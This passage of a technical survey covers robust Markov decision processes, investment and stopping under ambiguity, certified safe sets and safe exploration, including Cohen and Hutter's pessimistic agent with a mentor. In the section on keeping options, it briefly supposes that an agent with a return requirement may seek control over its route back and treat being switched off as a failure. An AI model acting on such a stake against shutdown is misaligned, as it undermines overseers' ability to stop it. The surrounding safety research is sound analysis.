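The agent chooses the least valuable of the three most often, because blocking that exit loses the least value. Balancing only the top two exits would guarantee 0.44, and balancing all four would guarantee 0.47. No policy can guarantee more than 0.51, because nature can block the top three exits with probabilities of 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, which makes each of them worth 0.51 to the agent and leaves the last exit worth 0.4. A fourth exit would have to be worth more than 0.51 to raise the guarantee.

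With an sa-rectangular set, nature can wait until it sees which exit the agent has drawn and then block it, so four exits are worth no more than one. Such a set also lets nature prepare a block on every exit in advance, which is why *Robust Markov Decision Processes* observes that nature does not need to adapt to the agent's policy in that case. Whether extra exits protect the agent therefore depends on which kind of uncertainty set the model uses.

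The blocking examples put the corridor at a disadvantage because nature blocks one of the hub's four exits but the corridor's only exit. If nature could block exits only at the hub, the corridor would be worth 0.7. The hub would be worth 0.8 if the agent learned which exit was blocked in time to choose another, and 0.51 otherwise, so the agent would prefer the hub only in the first case.

### Uniform contamination

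The first row of the table, with the same failure probability everywhere, extends to whole MDPs. In a contamination set, nature can replace the nominal next-state distribution with any other distribution, with a fixed small probability $R$:

$$\mathcal{P}_{sa} = \big\{ (1-R)\,\bar p_{sa} + R\,q \;:\; q \in \Delta(\mathcal{S}) \big\}.$$

The set is uniform if $R$ is the same for every state and action. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by the statistician Peter Huber from 1965 for this model, and consider it suitable for systems that face random perturbations, attacks or outliers in their data. The worst case is easy to compute, because nature puts all of $q$ on the lowest-valued state in the problem:

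$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') = (1-R)\sum_{s'} \bar p_{sa}(s')v(s') + R \min_{s'} v(s').$$

The earlier action has next states worth 10, 6 and 2 and a nominal expectation of 7.2. If no state is worth less than 2, its worst case under the contamination set with $R = 0.1$ is $0.9 \times 7.2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 6.68$, compared with 6.4 for a total-variation ball of radius 0.1. The contamination set lies inside that ball, and its worst case is milder because nature must take probability from all the next states in proportion to their nominal probabilities, not just from the best one.

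A robust planner with a uniform contamination set has the same optimal policies as an ordinary planner who uses the nominal kernel and multiplies the discount factor by $1-R$. To see this, suppose rewards depend only on the state and action, and let $m$ be the lowest robust value of any state. The robust Bellman equation is then

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} \bar p_{sa}(s')v(s') \Big\} + \gamma R m.$$

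The last term is the same for every state and action. Write $v(s) = u(s) + c$ for some constant $c$. Since the probabilities in each row add up to 1, the equation becomes

$$u(s) + c = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} \bar p_{sa}(s')u(s') \Big\} + \gamma(1-R)c + \gamma R m.$$

The constants cancel if

$$c = \frac{\gamma R m}{1-\gamma(1-R)}.$$

This leaves the ordinary Bellman equation for $u$ with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. That equation has only one solution, so $u$ is the ordinary value function at the lower discount factor. The robust values differ from $u$ by a constant. This constant changes every action's value in a state by the same amount, so the same actions are best in both problems.

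*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) proves the equivalence for costs instead of rewards by applying the two Bellman operators repeatedly and comparing the results. The last line of the proof omits the factor $\gamma R$ from the constant, but the omission doesn't affect the policy.

### What a shorter horizon does to distant options

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an ordinary planner has an effective horizon of 100 steps. With $R = 0.05$, the discount factor falls to $0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.9405$ and the effective horizon to about 17 steps. Even $R = 0.01$ cuts it to about 50. Raising $\gamma$ further doesn't lengthen the horizon much, because as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the effective horizon approaches $1/R$, which is 20 steps when $R = 0.05$.

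The robust planner's discount factor is lower because nature may intervene before the plan finishes. A plan that takes $n$ steps avoids interference with probability $(1-R)^n$, which multiplies the ordinary discount. For a reward 50 steps away, the ordinary planner multiplies its value by 0.61, while the robust planner multiplies it by less than 0.05.

Suppose the agent can take the corridor's exit, worth 0.7, or walk extra steps to reach the hub's best exit, worth 1.0. Without discounting, an ordinary planner would walk any distance. A robust planner with $R = 0.05$ and a trap worth 0 would walk at most six extra steps, since $0.95^6$ is about 0.74 and $0.95^7$ is about 0.70, just under the corridor's value. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ as well, the limits are 35 steps for the ordinary planner and 5 for the robust one.

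So uniform contamination does not make an agent avoid states with many successors. If the hub and the corridor are equally close, the agent still prefers the hub. But it places less value on options that only become useful later, so it will do less to reach a state whose advantage is a wide choice of actions 50 steps from now.

The robust policy also takes no precautions against the worst state. Suppose the nominal kernel never leads to the trap. Lowering the trap's value from 0 to −1,000 then lowers every state's robust value but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because nature can send the agent to the trap with probability $R$ whatever the agent does. Wang and colleagues present the equivalence as evidence that contamination sets have limited use. That seems right for questions about breadth and safety, since a uniform set can't represent one state as riskier or less well understood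 than another.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, use the shorter horizon to train agents that must also satisfy constraints in the worst case. They assume a fail state worth 0 that, like the trap, the agent can never leave. The constant $c$ is then zero, so each policy's robust value equals its ordinary value at the lower discount factor. Without this assumption, the worst state for reward may differ from the worst state for a constraint, and both can depend on the policy.

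Their experiment used a simulated car race with constraints on slow driving and on driving near the edge of the track. They trained a baseline with a discount factor of 0.95 and robust versions with 0.925 and 0.90. The lower discount factors correspond to $R$ of about 0.026 and 0.053, and they cut the effective horizon from 20 steps to about 13 and 10. They then changed the car's power, inertia, braking and steering, and scored every version with the original discount factor. The versions with shorter horizons satisfied the constraints better, and for some changes in steering they also earned more reward. The experiment covered only one task and averaged results over three random seeds. A shorter horizon can also make learning easier, so the experiment doesn't establish that protection against contamination caused the improvement.

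The equivalence holds for the best policy when the agent can choose its action freely in each state. It doesn't hold for comparisons between arbitrary policies. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $u^\pi$ be its ordinary value function at discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. The same algebra gives its robust value as

$$v^\pi(s) = u^\pi(s) + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{s'} u^\pi(s').$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.05$, the fraction is 4.95, so the value of the policy's worst state counts nearly five times as much as the value of its starting state. If the agent can choose freely in each state, some policy maximises $u^\pi$ in every state at once, so the extra term does not change what the agent does. A policy represented by a small neural network may have to do worse in one state to do better in another, and the robust objective then gives the worst state more weight than a shorter horizon alone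 would. Wang and Zou's formula for improving such policies therefore has two terms, one for states the agent visits from its usual start and one for states it visits from the worst state.

### When the risk differs between states

If $R$ depends on the state, written $R_s$, the last term of the robust Bellman equation becomes $\gamma R_s m$, and a single constant can no longer cancel it unless $m$ is zero. Even when $m$ is zero, each state has its own discount factor, $\gamma(1-R_s)$.

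No single discount factor can reproduce the robust choice in the second row of the table. There, the agent faces contamination of 0.4 at the hub and 0.1 in the corridor, and prefers the corridor. An ordinary planner with discount factor $\delta$ values the best exit at $\delta$ from the hub and $0.7\delta$ from the corridor, so it prefers the hub for every positive $\delta$.

The trap's value now also affects the choice between the hub and the corridor. If $R$ is 0.1 in both places, lowering the trap's value from 0 to −1 reduces both values by 0.1, and the hub stays ahead by 0.27. If $R$ is 0.4 at the hub and 0.1 in the corridor, the same change lowers the hub's value from 0.60 to 0.20 and the corridor's from 0.63 to 0.53. The corridor's lead grows from 0.03 to 0.33, which gives the agent a strong reason to avoid the hub.

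The equivalence can also fail when $R$ is the same everywhere. If rewards depend on the next state, or if nature can reach only the successors that the nominal kernel allows, the worst outcome may differ between actions. The previously constant term then affects which action is best.

When $R_s$ differs between states, the fraction of a distant option's value that survives depends on the $R_s$ of each state along the route, not just the number of steps. Suppose there is no discounting, the trap is worth 0, and two routes lead to the same reward with certainty under the nominal kernel. One takes 50 steps through well-understood states with $R_s = 0.001$ and keeps 95% of the reward's value. The other takes five steps through states with $R_s = 0.05$ and keeps 77%. The robust planner takes the long route, but an ordinary planner with any fixed discount factor between 0 and 1 would take the short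 one.

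## How ambiguity changes the value of waiting

The agent at the hub had to choose an exit immediately, but agents can often wait. Waiting is valuable when a choice is irreversible, because the agent may learn something in the meantime that makes it choose differently. Economists have worked out how ambiguity affects this value, mostly for firms deciding when to invest or close.

### Stopping now or continuing

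In an optimal stopping problem, the agent has two actions in each state $s$. It can stop, collect a payoff $g(s)$ and make no further choices, or it can continue, receive $r(s)$ and choose again at the next step. If nature picks the next-state distribution from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$, the robust Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\; r(s) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') \Big\}.$$

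Economists call the members of such a set "multiple priors". Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, start from this equation, in which nature can affect only the value of continuing. A larger set lowers that value but does not change $g(s)$. An agent that was willing to stop in some state therefore remains willing, and may stop in other states too.

If the payoff from stopping also depends on unknown probabilities, the agent has to use a worst case for $g(s)$ as well. Ambiguity then lowers the value of both actions, and the agent's choice depends on which falls further.

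Suppose a shop owner can sell up now, or stay open for a year at a loss of 3 and then decide whether to sell or carry on. Carrying on will be worth 20 if trade has recovered by then and 0 if it hasn't. Let $p$ be the probability of recovery and $k$ the expected sale price, which is the same in both years and at most 20. The owner learns nothing more about the price by waiting. Without discounting, selling now is worth $k$ and waiting is worth

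$$-3 + 20p + (1-p)k,$$

so the owner should wait if $p(20-k)$ is more than 3.

| What the owner knows | Sell now | Wait | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p = 0.5$ and $k = 12$ | 12 | 13 | Wait |
| $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, $k = 12$ | 12 | 11.4 | Sell |
| $p = 0.5$ and $k = 16$ | 16 | 15 | Sell |
| $p = 0.5$, $k$ is between 12 and 20 | 12 | 13 | Wait |

Ambiguity about the recovery makes the owner sell sooner, but ambiguity about the price makes waiting more attractive. It lowers the value of selling now by 4 but the value of waiting by only 2, because an owner who waits sells only half the time. When both the recovery and the price are ambiguous, either effect can be larger. If $p$ may be as low as 0.3, the owner sells when the worst price is 12 and waits when it is 9.

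Miao and Wang prove that the same pattern holds for a firm that can leave its industry at any time. They suggest that ambiguity about demand might help explain why many IT firms closed quickly in the recession of the early 2000s. They give no data to support this, and their model predicts the opposite if the firms were unsure enough about what they would get by closing.

The stopping equation also needs a rectangular set, as in the recursive multiple-priors model that Miao and Wang use. Without one, an agent that works backwards can choose a plan that guarantees less than another available plan, as the courier did by choosing again each morning. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) gives an example in which such an agent stops at once, although waiting to the end would guarantee more.

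### When the agent ignores the value of waiting

An ordinary investor who can wait will turn down some profitable projects in the hope of a better one. Miao and Wang calculate how much of this patience survives when the uncertainty is a contamination set, in which nature picks the next project value with probability $R$. If a project costs $I$, the investor accepts any value above a threshold $x^*$ that satisfies

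$$x^* - I = \frac{\gamma(1-R)}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x - x^*, 0)\big],$$

where the average is over the nominal distribution of project values.

Suppose each period brings a new project whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, investing costs 100, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without ambiguity, the investor waits for a project worth at least 152. This threshold falls to 140 at $R = 0.5$, 116 at $R = 0.9$ and 100 at $R = 1$. In the last case, nature can make every future project worthless, so the investor takes the first one that covers its cost. This is the net present value rule, and it is optimal for an investor who knows nothing about future projects and plans for the worst, although the usual objection to it is that it ignores the value of waiting.

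Here, contamination affects waiting but not investing, so the earlier equivalence with a shorter horizon doesn't hold. At $R = 0.5$, an ordinary investor with the reduced discount factor of 0.45 would accept anything above 115, while the robust investor waits for 140. A bad draw only delays the robust investor, who can reject it and wait for another.

Ambiguity has the opposite effect if the project pays a stream of uncertain profits, because it lowers the value of the project more than it lowers the value of waiting. Suppose each period's profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and the investor sees the current profit before paying the cost of 100. Miao and Wang's formula gives an investment threshold of 15.2 without ambiguity, 16.8 at $R = 0.05$ and 19.1 at $R = 0.1$. Above $R = 0.11$, the investor never invests, however high the current profit.

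### What remains uncertain after the choice

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002; journal version 2007) studies a firm that owns a patent and can choose when to build a factory to use it. Once the factory is built, its profits follow a random path with average growth rate $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$. The firm knows $\sigma$ but thinks the growth rate could be anywhere from $\mu - \kappa\sigma$ to $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, so $\kappa$ measures the ambiguity. In the worst case, the growth rate is always $\mu - \kappa\sigma$.

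Suppose the discount rate is 10%, growth is 2%, volatility is 20% and the factory costs 100 to build. Under their formulas, without ambiguity, the firm builds once profits reach 14.5 a year. If $\kappa = 0.2$, growth may be as low as −2%, and the firm waits until profits reach 16.9. Yet the firm values the factory at only 141 when it builds, down from 181 without ambiguity. It demands a smaller margin over the cost because waiting is worth less to it, but profits must be higher before it values the factory at even 141.

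*Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009) considers problems in which the agent receives its whole payoff on stopping. It shows that the worst case is easy to find if good news always raises the payoff, and applies this idea to parking. A driver wants to park close to a destination but doesn't know what share of the spaces are free. The best worst-case policy treats the lowest plausible share as the true one. If that share is 1%, the driver should take the first free space within 68 spaces of the destination. A driver who knew that 5% were free would wait until 13 spaces away. Ambiguity makes the driver stop sooner because the number of free spaces no longer matters once the driver has parked.

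Both models use worst-case reasoning with rectangular sets, so the method doesn't explain the difference. In an earlier model of job search, Nishimura and Ozaki had found that ambiguity makes people accept lower wages and stop looking sooner. Their explanation is that accepting a job ends the uncertainty, whereas building a factory exposes the firm to it. For example, if the firm could sell the finished factory at once, at a market price that followed the same kind of random path, ambiguity would lower the price at which it built from 181 to 141, so it would invest sooner.

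Many real choices fall between these cases because the payoff is a single sum that arrives late. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, finds that a long enough delay reverses the effect of ambiguity. Suppose the firm receives the sale price and pays the cost some years after it commits. With a five-year delay, ambiguity still lowers the price at which the firm commits, from 164 to 156. With a ten-year delay, ambiguity raises this threshold from 148 to 172, because the sale price can fall a long way in ten years and the firm can no longer back out.

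*A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* (Ferrari, Li and Riedel, 2020) models a firm that can add capacity gradually but never remove it. The firm builds less capacity when there is more ambiguity about the growth of demand.

A worst-case planner can wait longer or less long than an ordinary one, depending on where the uncertainty lies. It tends to commit early when the consequences of committing are well understood, and to hold back when the uncertainty is about those consequences.

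### Ambiguity and volatility

Ordinary volatility raises the value of waiting, because an agent that can wait benefits from good outcomes and can decline to invest after bad ones. In the patent example with profits of 10 a year, the unused patent is worth about 35. Raising volatility from 20% to 30% increases this to 44, while allowing for growth as low as −2% cuts it to 7. Both changes delay building, so an observer couldn't tell from the delay alone which had occurred. If the firm could sell the factory immediately, higher volatility would raise the price at which it builds from 181 to 226, whereas ambiguity would lower it to 141. The two effects are not fully separate in this model, because the worst-case growth rate $\mu-\kappa\sigma$ falls when volatility rises. Delaney shows that, with enough ambiguity, more volatility can lead to earlier investment.

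### Evidence from executives' stock options

Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price until an expiry date. An executive who exercises an option and sells the shares gets a known sum but gives up the chance of a larger one later. This resembles the case in which stopping ends the uncertainty, so executives should hold their options longer when the share price is volatile and exercise them sooner when its prospects are ambiguous.

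Izhakian and Yermack (2014) tested both predictions in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*. Their data covered 63,244 option grants to 19,192 people at 3,006 companies between 1996 and 2013. For each month in which someone could have exercised an option at a profit, they recorded the share of the grant that the person exercised, for a total of about 2.1 million observations.

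They used each stock's five-minute returns to estimate, for every trading day, the probability of a return below the risk-free interest rate. They measured ambiguity as the standard deviation of these daily probabilities over a month, and used its past values to forecast the next month's ambiguity. On this measure, a stock with a 50% chance of a loss every day has no ambiguity, however much its price moves, while a stock whose chance of a loss switches between 30% and 70% has a lot. The correlation between expected ambiguity and expected volatility was only 0.19, so the two measures capture different things.

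In an average month, people exercised 2.54% of a grant. They exercised about 0.18 percentage points less (roughly 7% of the average) when expected volatility was one standard deviation higher, and about 0.07 points more (roughly 3%) when expected ambiguity was one standard deviation higher. Both effects had the predicted sign, and kept it when Izhakian and Yermack looked only at chief executives, or only at the most volatile or most ambiguous stocks. When they used forecasts from a month earlier, the ambiguity coefficient fell by about two-thirds, but the volatility coefficient fell by only about an eighth.

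The result for volatility also matters because earlier studies disagreed about it. Of the six that Izhakian and Yermack list, three linked volatility to earlier exercise (one only weakly), one linked it to later exercise, and two found no clear pattern.

A study like this can show that executives' choices vary with measured ambiguity in the direction the theory predicts, across thousands of companies and with real money at stake, but not that executives reason from a worst case. Izhakian and Yermack derived their prediction from a different model, in which people give less weight to an outcome the more uncertain its probability is. Any theory in which ambiguity makes an option less attractive would predict an effect in the same direction.

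Izhakian and Yermack do not observe what executives believe. An executive may know why the odds of a loss changed from one day to the next, or may be unsure about a stock whose measured odds hardly move. Ambiguity was also not randomly assigned, so something else that moves with it, such as news about the company, could prompt people to sell. Finally, the researchers dropped grants that nobody exercised, so their results concern when people exercise, not whether they do.

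Much of the behaviour also remains unexplained. Izhakian and Yermack's fullest model accounts for 6% of the variation in monthly exercises, even with separate baselines for each person, company and year. Klein and Maug (2019) studied how 14,000 top US executives exercised their options and found that the factors in existing theories had low or moderate explanatory power. Variables representing the wish to diversify, a standard explanation for early exercise, explained particularly little.

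## Agents that keep to what is known to be safe

A robust planner still averages over good and bad outcomes under the worst-case transition kernel, so a large enough reward can justify some risk of disaster. Designers of aircraft and robots often want a stricter rule, that the agent never enter certain states, however large the reward. To obey this rule, the agent must stay in states from which it can keep avoiding the forbidden ones, and control engineers have methods for working out which states those are.

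### Certified safe sets

Suppose a designer marks some states as unacceptable. Let $K$ be the set of all other states, and let $N(s,a)$ be the set of next states that have positive probability under at least one kernel in the uncertainty set. A set $S \subseteq K$ is robustly safe if

$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } N(s,a) \subseteq S.$$

An agent that starts in $S$ and always takes such an action stays in $S$ forever, whichever kernel nature picks. Control theorists call $S$ a robust controlled invariant set. According to *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026), research on the different versions of this idea shares the aim of finding the largest part of the acceptable region in which a system can remain indefinitely.

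With finitely many states, a short algorithm finds that largest set. It starts with $K$ and discards every state in which no action keeps all possible next states inside the current set. Discarding a state may leave others without a suitable action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. It never discards a state that belongs to a robustly safe set, because that state always has an action whose possible next states all remain in the current set.

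*Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2024) uses the same procedure for uncertain linear systems with no action left to choose. After $n$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the system cannot break its constraints within $n$ steps.

Consider a warehouse robot with five states, of which only "fallen" is unacceptable.

| State | First action leads to | Second action leads to |
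| --- | --- | --- |
| Dock | Dock | Aisle |
| Aisle | Dock | Ramp |
| Ramp | Aisle or ledge | Ledge |
| Ledge | Ramp or fallen | Fallen |
| Fallen | Fallen | Fallen |

The first round discards the ledge, where either action may end in a fall. The ramp stays in the set because the robot can't fall directly from it. The second round discards the ramp, since both actions there may lead to the ledge. The third round changes nothing, so the largest safe set is the dock and the aisle.

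Now suppose the floor may be wet, so a robot backing out of the aisle could slide onto the ramp. The algorithm then discards the aisle as well, leaving only the dock. If the robot might also roll out of the dock while waiting, no safe state remains.

Adding uncertainty by enlarging any of the sets $N(s,a)$ can never enlarge the safe set, because any set that is safe with the larger sets of outcomes is also safe with the smaller ones, using the same actions. Adding actions can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. For example, a brake that holds the robot still on the ledge would make the ledge safe, and therefore the ramp too.

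An action is acceptable if and only if all its possible outcomes are in the set, whether there are two or a hundred. But a planner with little information about an action has to count more outcomes as possible, so this rule tends to keep an agent away from unfamiliar places.

The rule also ignores probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of sliding onto the ramp rules out the aisle just as a 50% chance would.

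This strictness makes more sense when the agent must stay safe forever. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves, for the systems it studies, that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the acceptable region contains a nonempty robustly safe set. In a finite problem without such a set, the agent has at least some fixed chance of leaving the acceptable region every few steps, so it eventually leaves.

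A robot that starts on the ramp may still reach the aisle and then stay safe. The same paper therefore divides the problem into finding a robustly safe set and bounding the chance of reaching it without an accident. Because the equations for the largest safe set are generally intractable in its continuous-state setting, the paper computes a smaller safe set.

A designer may accept some risk on a mission of limited length. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) looks for sets in which some policy keeps the agent for $N$ steps with a chosen probability. Its method also shrinks the set repeatedly, but estimates from data which states to discard because the transition kernel is unknown.

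### The way back

A robustly safe set may still contain places the agent cannot leave. A rover can drive around the floor of a steep-walled crater without damage, so the crater floor is robustly safe. But if the rover enters the crater to explore, it cannot climb out to explore anywhere else.

Most exploration algorithms assume that this can't happen, because some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the assumption with a requirement. Their agent has a probability distribution over kernels and a home state, and someone may recall it at a random time. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

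$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets home with } \pi_r \text{ after a recall from } \pi_o)\big] \ge \delta.$$

The condition averages over transition kernels, so it is Bayesian rather than worst-case. They considered Nilim and El Ghaoui's robust method but saw no way to use it to constrain safety while maximising a different objective.

The same return policy must work for all kernels. Suppose the agent can cross a river and knows that exactly one of two bridges leads back, but has no idea which. A way back exists under either kernel, but an agent that gets only one try has an even chance of choosing the right bridge. The crossing would count as safe under a weaker definition that required only that some way back exist under each kernel.

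Once a designer accepts some risk, safety is a property of the whole policy, and a list of safe states is no longer enough to define it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. The policies differ in what the agent does in that state and how often.

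Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a planner can check efficiently. They replace the uncertain kernel with its average and subtract a penalty for uncertainty about each move. If the agent is 80% sure that a move is possible, the penalty is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. They found that half this penalty would have been enough, so the method rejects some safe policies.

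### Simulated rovers on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, which made craters easy to enter and hard to leave. It started with rough satellite data and measured the terrain's height more precisely as it got closer. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and they scored it by how much it reduced the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the rover's height map.

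| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |

The rover with no return requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the rover with the strictest requirement of the other three learned more than twice as much. Among those three, a looser requirement allowed much more exploration. A requirement of 1.0 was impossible to meet. Using the average kernel without the penalty did as badly as having no requirement. The test covered one piece of terrain and didn't measure how often rovers at each level could get home.

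*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety score, which must stay above a threshold, and the agent assumes that the score changes gradually between nearby states. For example, if a measured score is at least 3 above the threshold and can change by at most 1 per metre, then every state within 3 metres is safe. The agent adds a state to its safe set only if the evidence shows that the state is safe, the agent can reach it in one step from the current set, and the agent can return through safe states.

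They proved that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Moldovan and Abbeel's method had no guarantee of complete exploration and had to solve a large optimisation problem at every step.

Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm at the same Martian coordinates, on a 120-by-70-metre area divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but slopes above 25 degrees counted as unsafe. In 525 iterations it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the return requirement, it quickly got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move. When the algorithm kept both requirements but didn't seek measurements that might enlarge the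 safe set, the rover stayed safe but explored little.

The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, because the required ones made the rover too cautious. The results therefore support the method in practice but don't test the guarantee.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. It assumes instead that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If an action's results differ by at most twice the distance between starting states, observing that action one metre away locates its result to within two metres. Several observations narrow the range further, because the result must be consistent with all of them.

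Their algorithm runs the discarding procedure in reverse. It starts with a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, and adds a state whenever some action there can only lead to states already in the set. New observations can only rule out possible results, so the safe set never shrinks. The guarantee holds with certainty, rather than with high probability, if the dynamics are deterministic and the designer hasn't underestimated how fast results can change.

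### Keeping options without adding new ones

In Turchetta and colleagues' method, the agent can always travel between any two states in its safe set without leaving the set, so it keeps every option it has there. To an observer, it may look like an agent that values options for their own sake.

An agent with a return requirement won't take a one-way step, even to a place with many more options. Suppose a one-way door leads to a hub with a hundred good exits, none of which leads home. An ordinary planner would probably go through, but this agent would stay where it is, however valuable the exits are and however certain it is about them. Its safe set can grow as it learns, but only to include states it can safely reach and return from.

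The requirement that the agent be able to return limits only irreversible gains. The agent may enter any territory it can leave again. It may also have a reason to control what happens to its route back, since a blocked route would break the constraint. Being switched off would also break it if the designer counts that as failing to return.

### Planning for the worst of the likely models

All of these methods need a designer to specify what counts as unacceptable, or at least to supply a safe starting set. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that avoids failures nobody has thought to describe. They object that robust planning for MDPs assumes roughly known transition probabilities everywhere, which would require the agent to have already observed the failures it is supposed to avoid.

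Cohen and Hutter's agent has a countable set $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models. Each model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, which can depend on the entire history, so the agent might never be in the same state twice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent gives each model $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$. They also assume that true rewards never fall below some positive number, so the agent can always consider outcomes worse than any it has seen.

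The parameter $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. At each step the agent ranks the models by their current weight and takes them in order until their total weight exceeds $\beta$. If the weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, then $\beta = 0.9$ selects the first three models and $\beta = 0.99$ selects all five. Let $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ be the selected set at time $t$ and $h$ the history so far. The agent follows

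$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

where $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the expected discounted reward from now on if $\nu$ is true, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

This is robust planning in which the agent's own beliefs determine the uncertainty set. The set is not rectangular, because the same model has to apply to the whole future. The agent also replans at every step, so, like the courier by the lake, it may abandon a plan it preferred earlier. Infra-Bayesian agents, which also plan for the worst case, use an update rule meant to prevent this. The algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix instead takes a new minimum at every future step, which amounts to planning with the rectangular extension and can be more pessimistic than the policy they define.

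### When the agent asks for help

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it might never discover a better way to act. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose an action for it. The agent learns a second set of weights over models of how the mentor behaves.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights. It calculates the value $X$ of acting like that mentor in that world and compares it with its own worst-case value $Y$. It asks if $X$ is greater than $Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a positive random number, and also whenever $Y = 0$. For example, if $Z$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, $X$ is 0.7 and $Y$ is 0.4, the agent asks with probability 0.15.

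Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking tends to zero, and that with probability 1

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \big[ V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h) \big] \ge 0,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The proof relies on the fact that all the selected models eventually agree with the truth about the policy the agent is following. If the mentor's way of acting kept looking better in some plausible world, the agent would keep asking, and would learn either that this world was wrong or how to do as well itself.

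The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

However, comparing the agent with a mentor "from the same position" weakens the guarantee. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Once an agent has taken the bad action, its later actions can't change its reward, so it does as well as any mentor placed in the same position. That agent would satisfy Cohen and Hutter's performance result, so protection against such mistakes has to come from their safety theorem.

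### Why it avoids unprecedented events

Let $E$ be any event that depends on the history and the agent's next action, such as "this action will probably email the whole company". Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. If $E$ ever does happen, it first happens when the mentor is choosing. The constant $c_E$ is positive and depends on how complicated $E$ is.

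The proof uses an imaginary world $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two worlds predict the same observations, so the weight of $\mu_E$ remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of the true world.

If that weight is more than $1-\beta$, then $\mu_E$ must be in the selected set, because the total weight of the models left out is less than $1-\beta$. The worst-case value of any action that causes $E$ is then zero. The agent picks an action with a positive worst-case value if there is one. Otherwise $Y = 0$ and it asks the mentor.

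The remaining risk is that misleading observations lower the weight of the true environment $\mu_E$ so far that it drops out of the set. The probability that this weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, which gives the bound.

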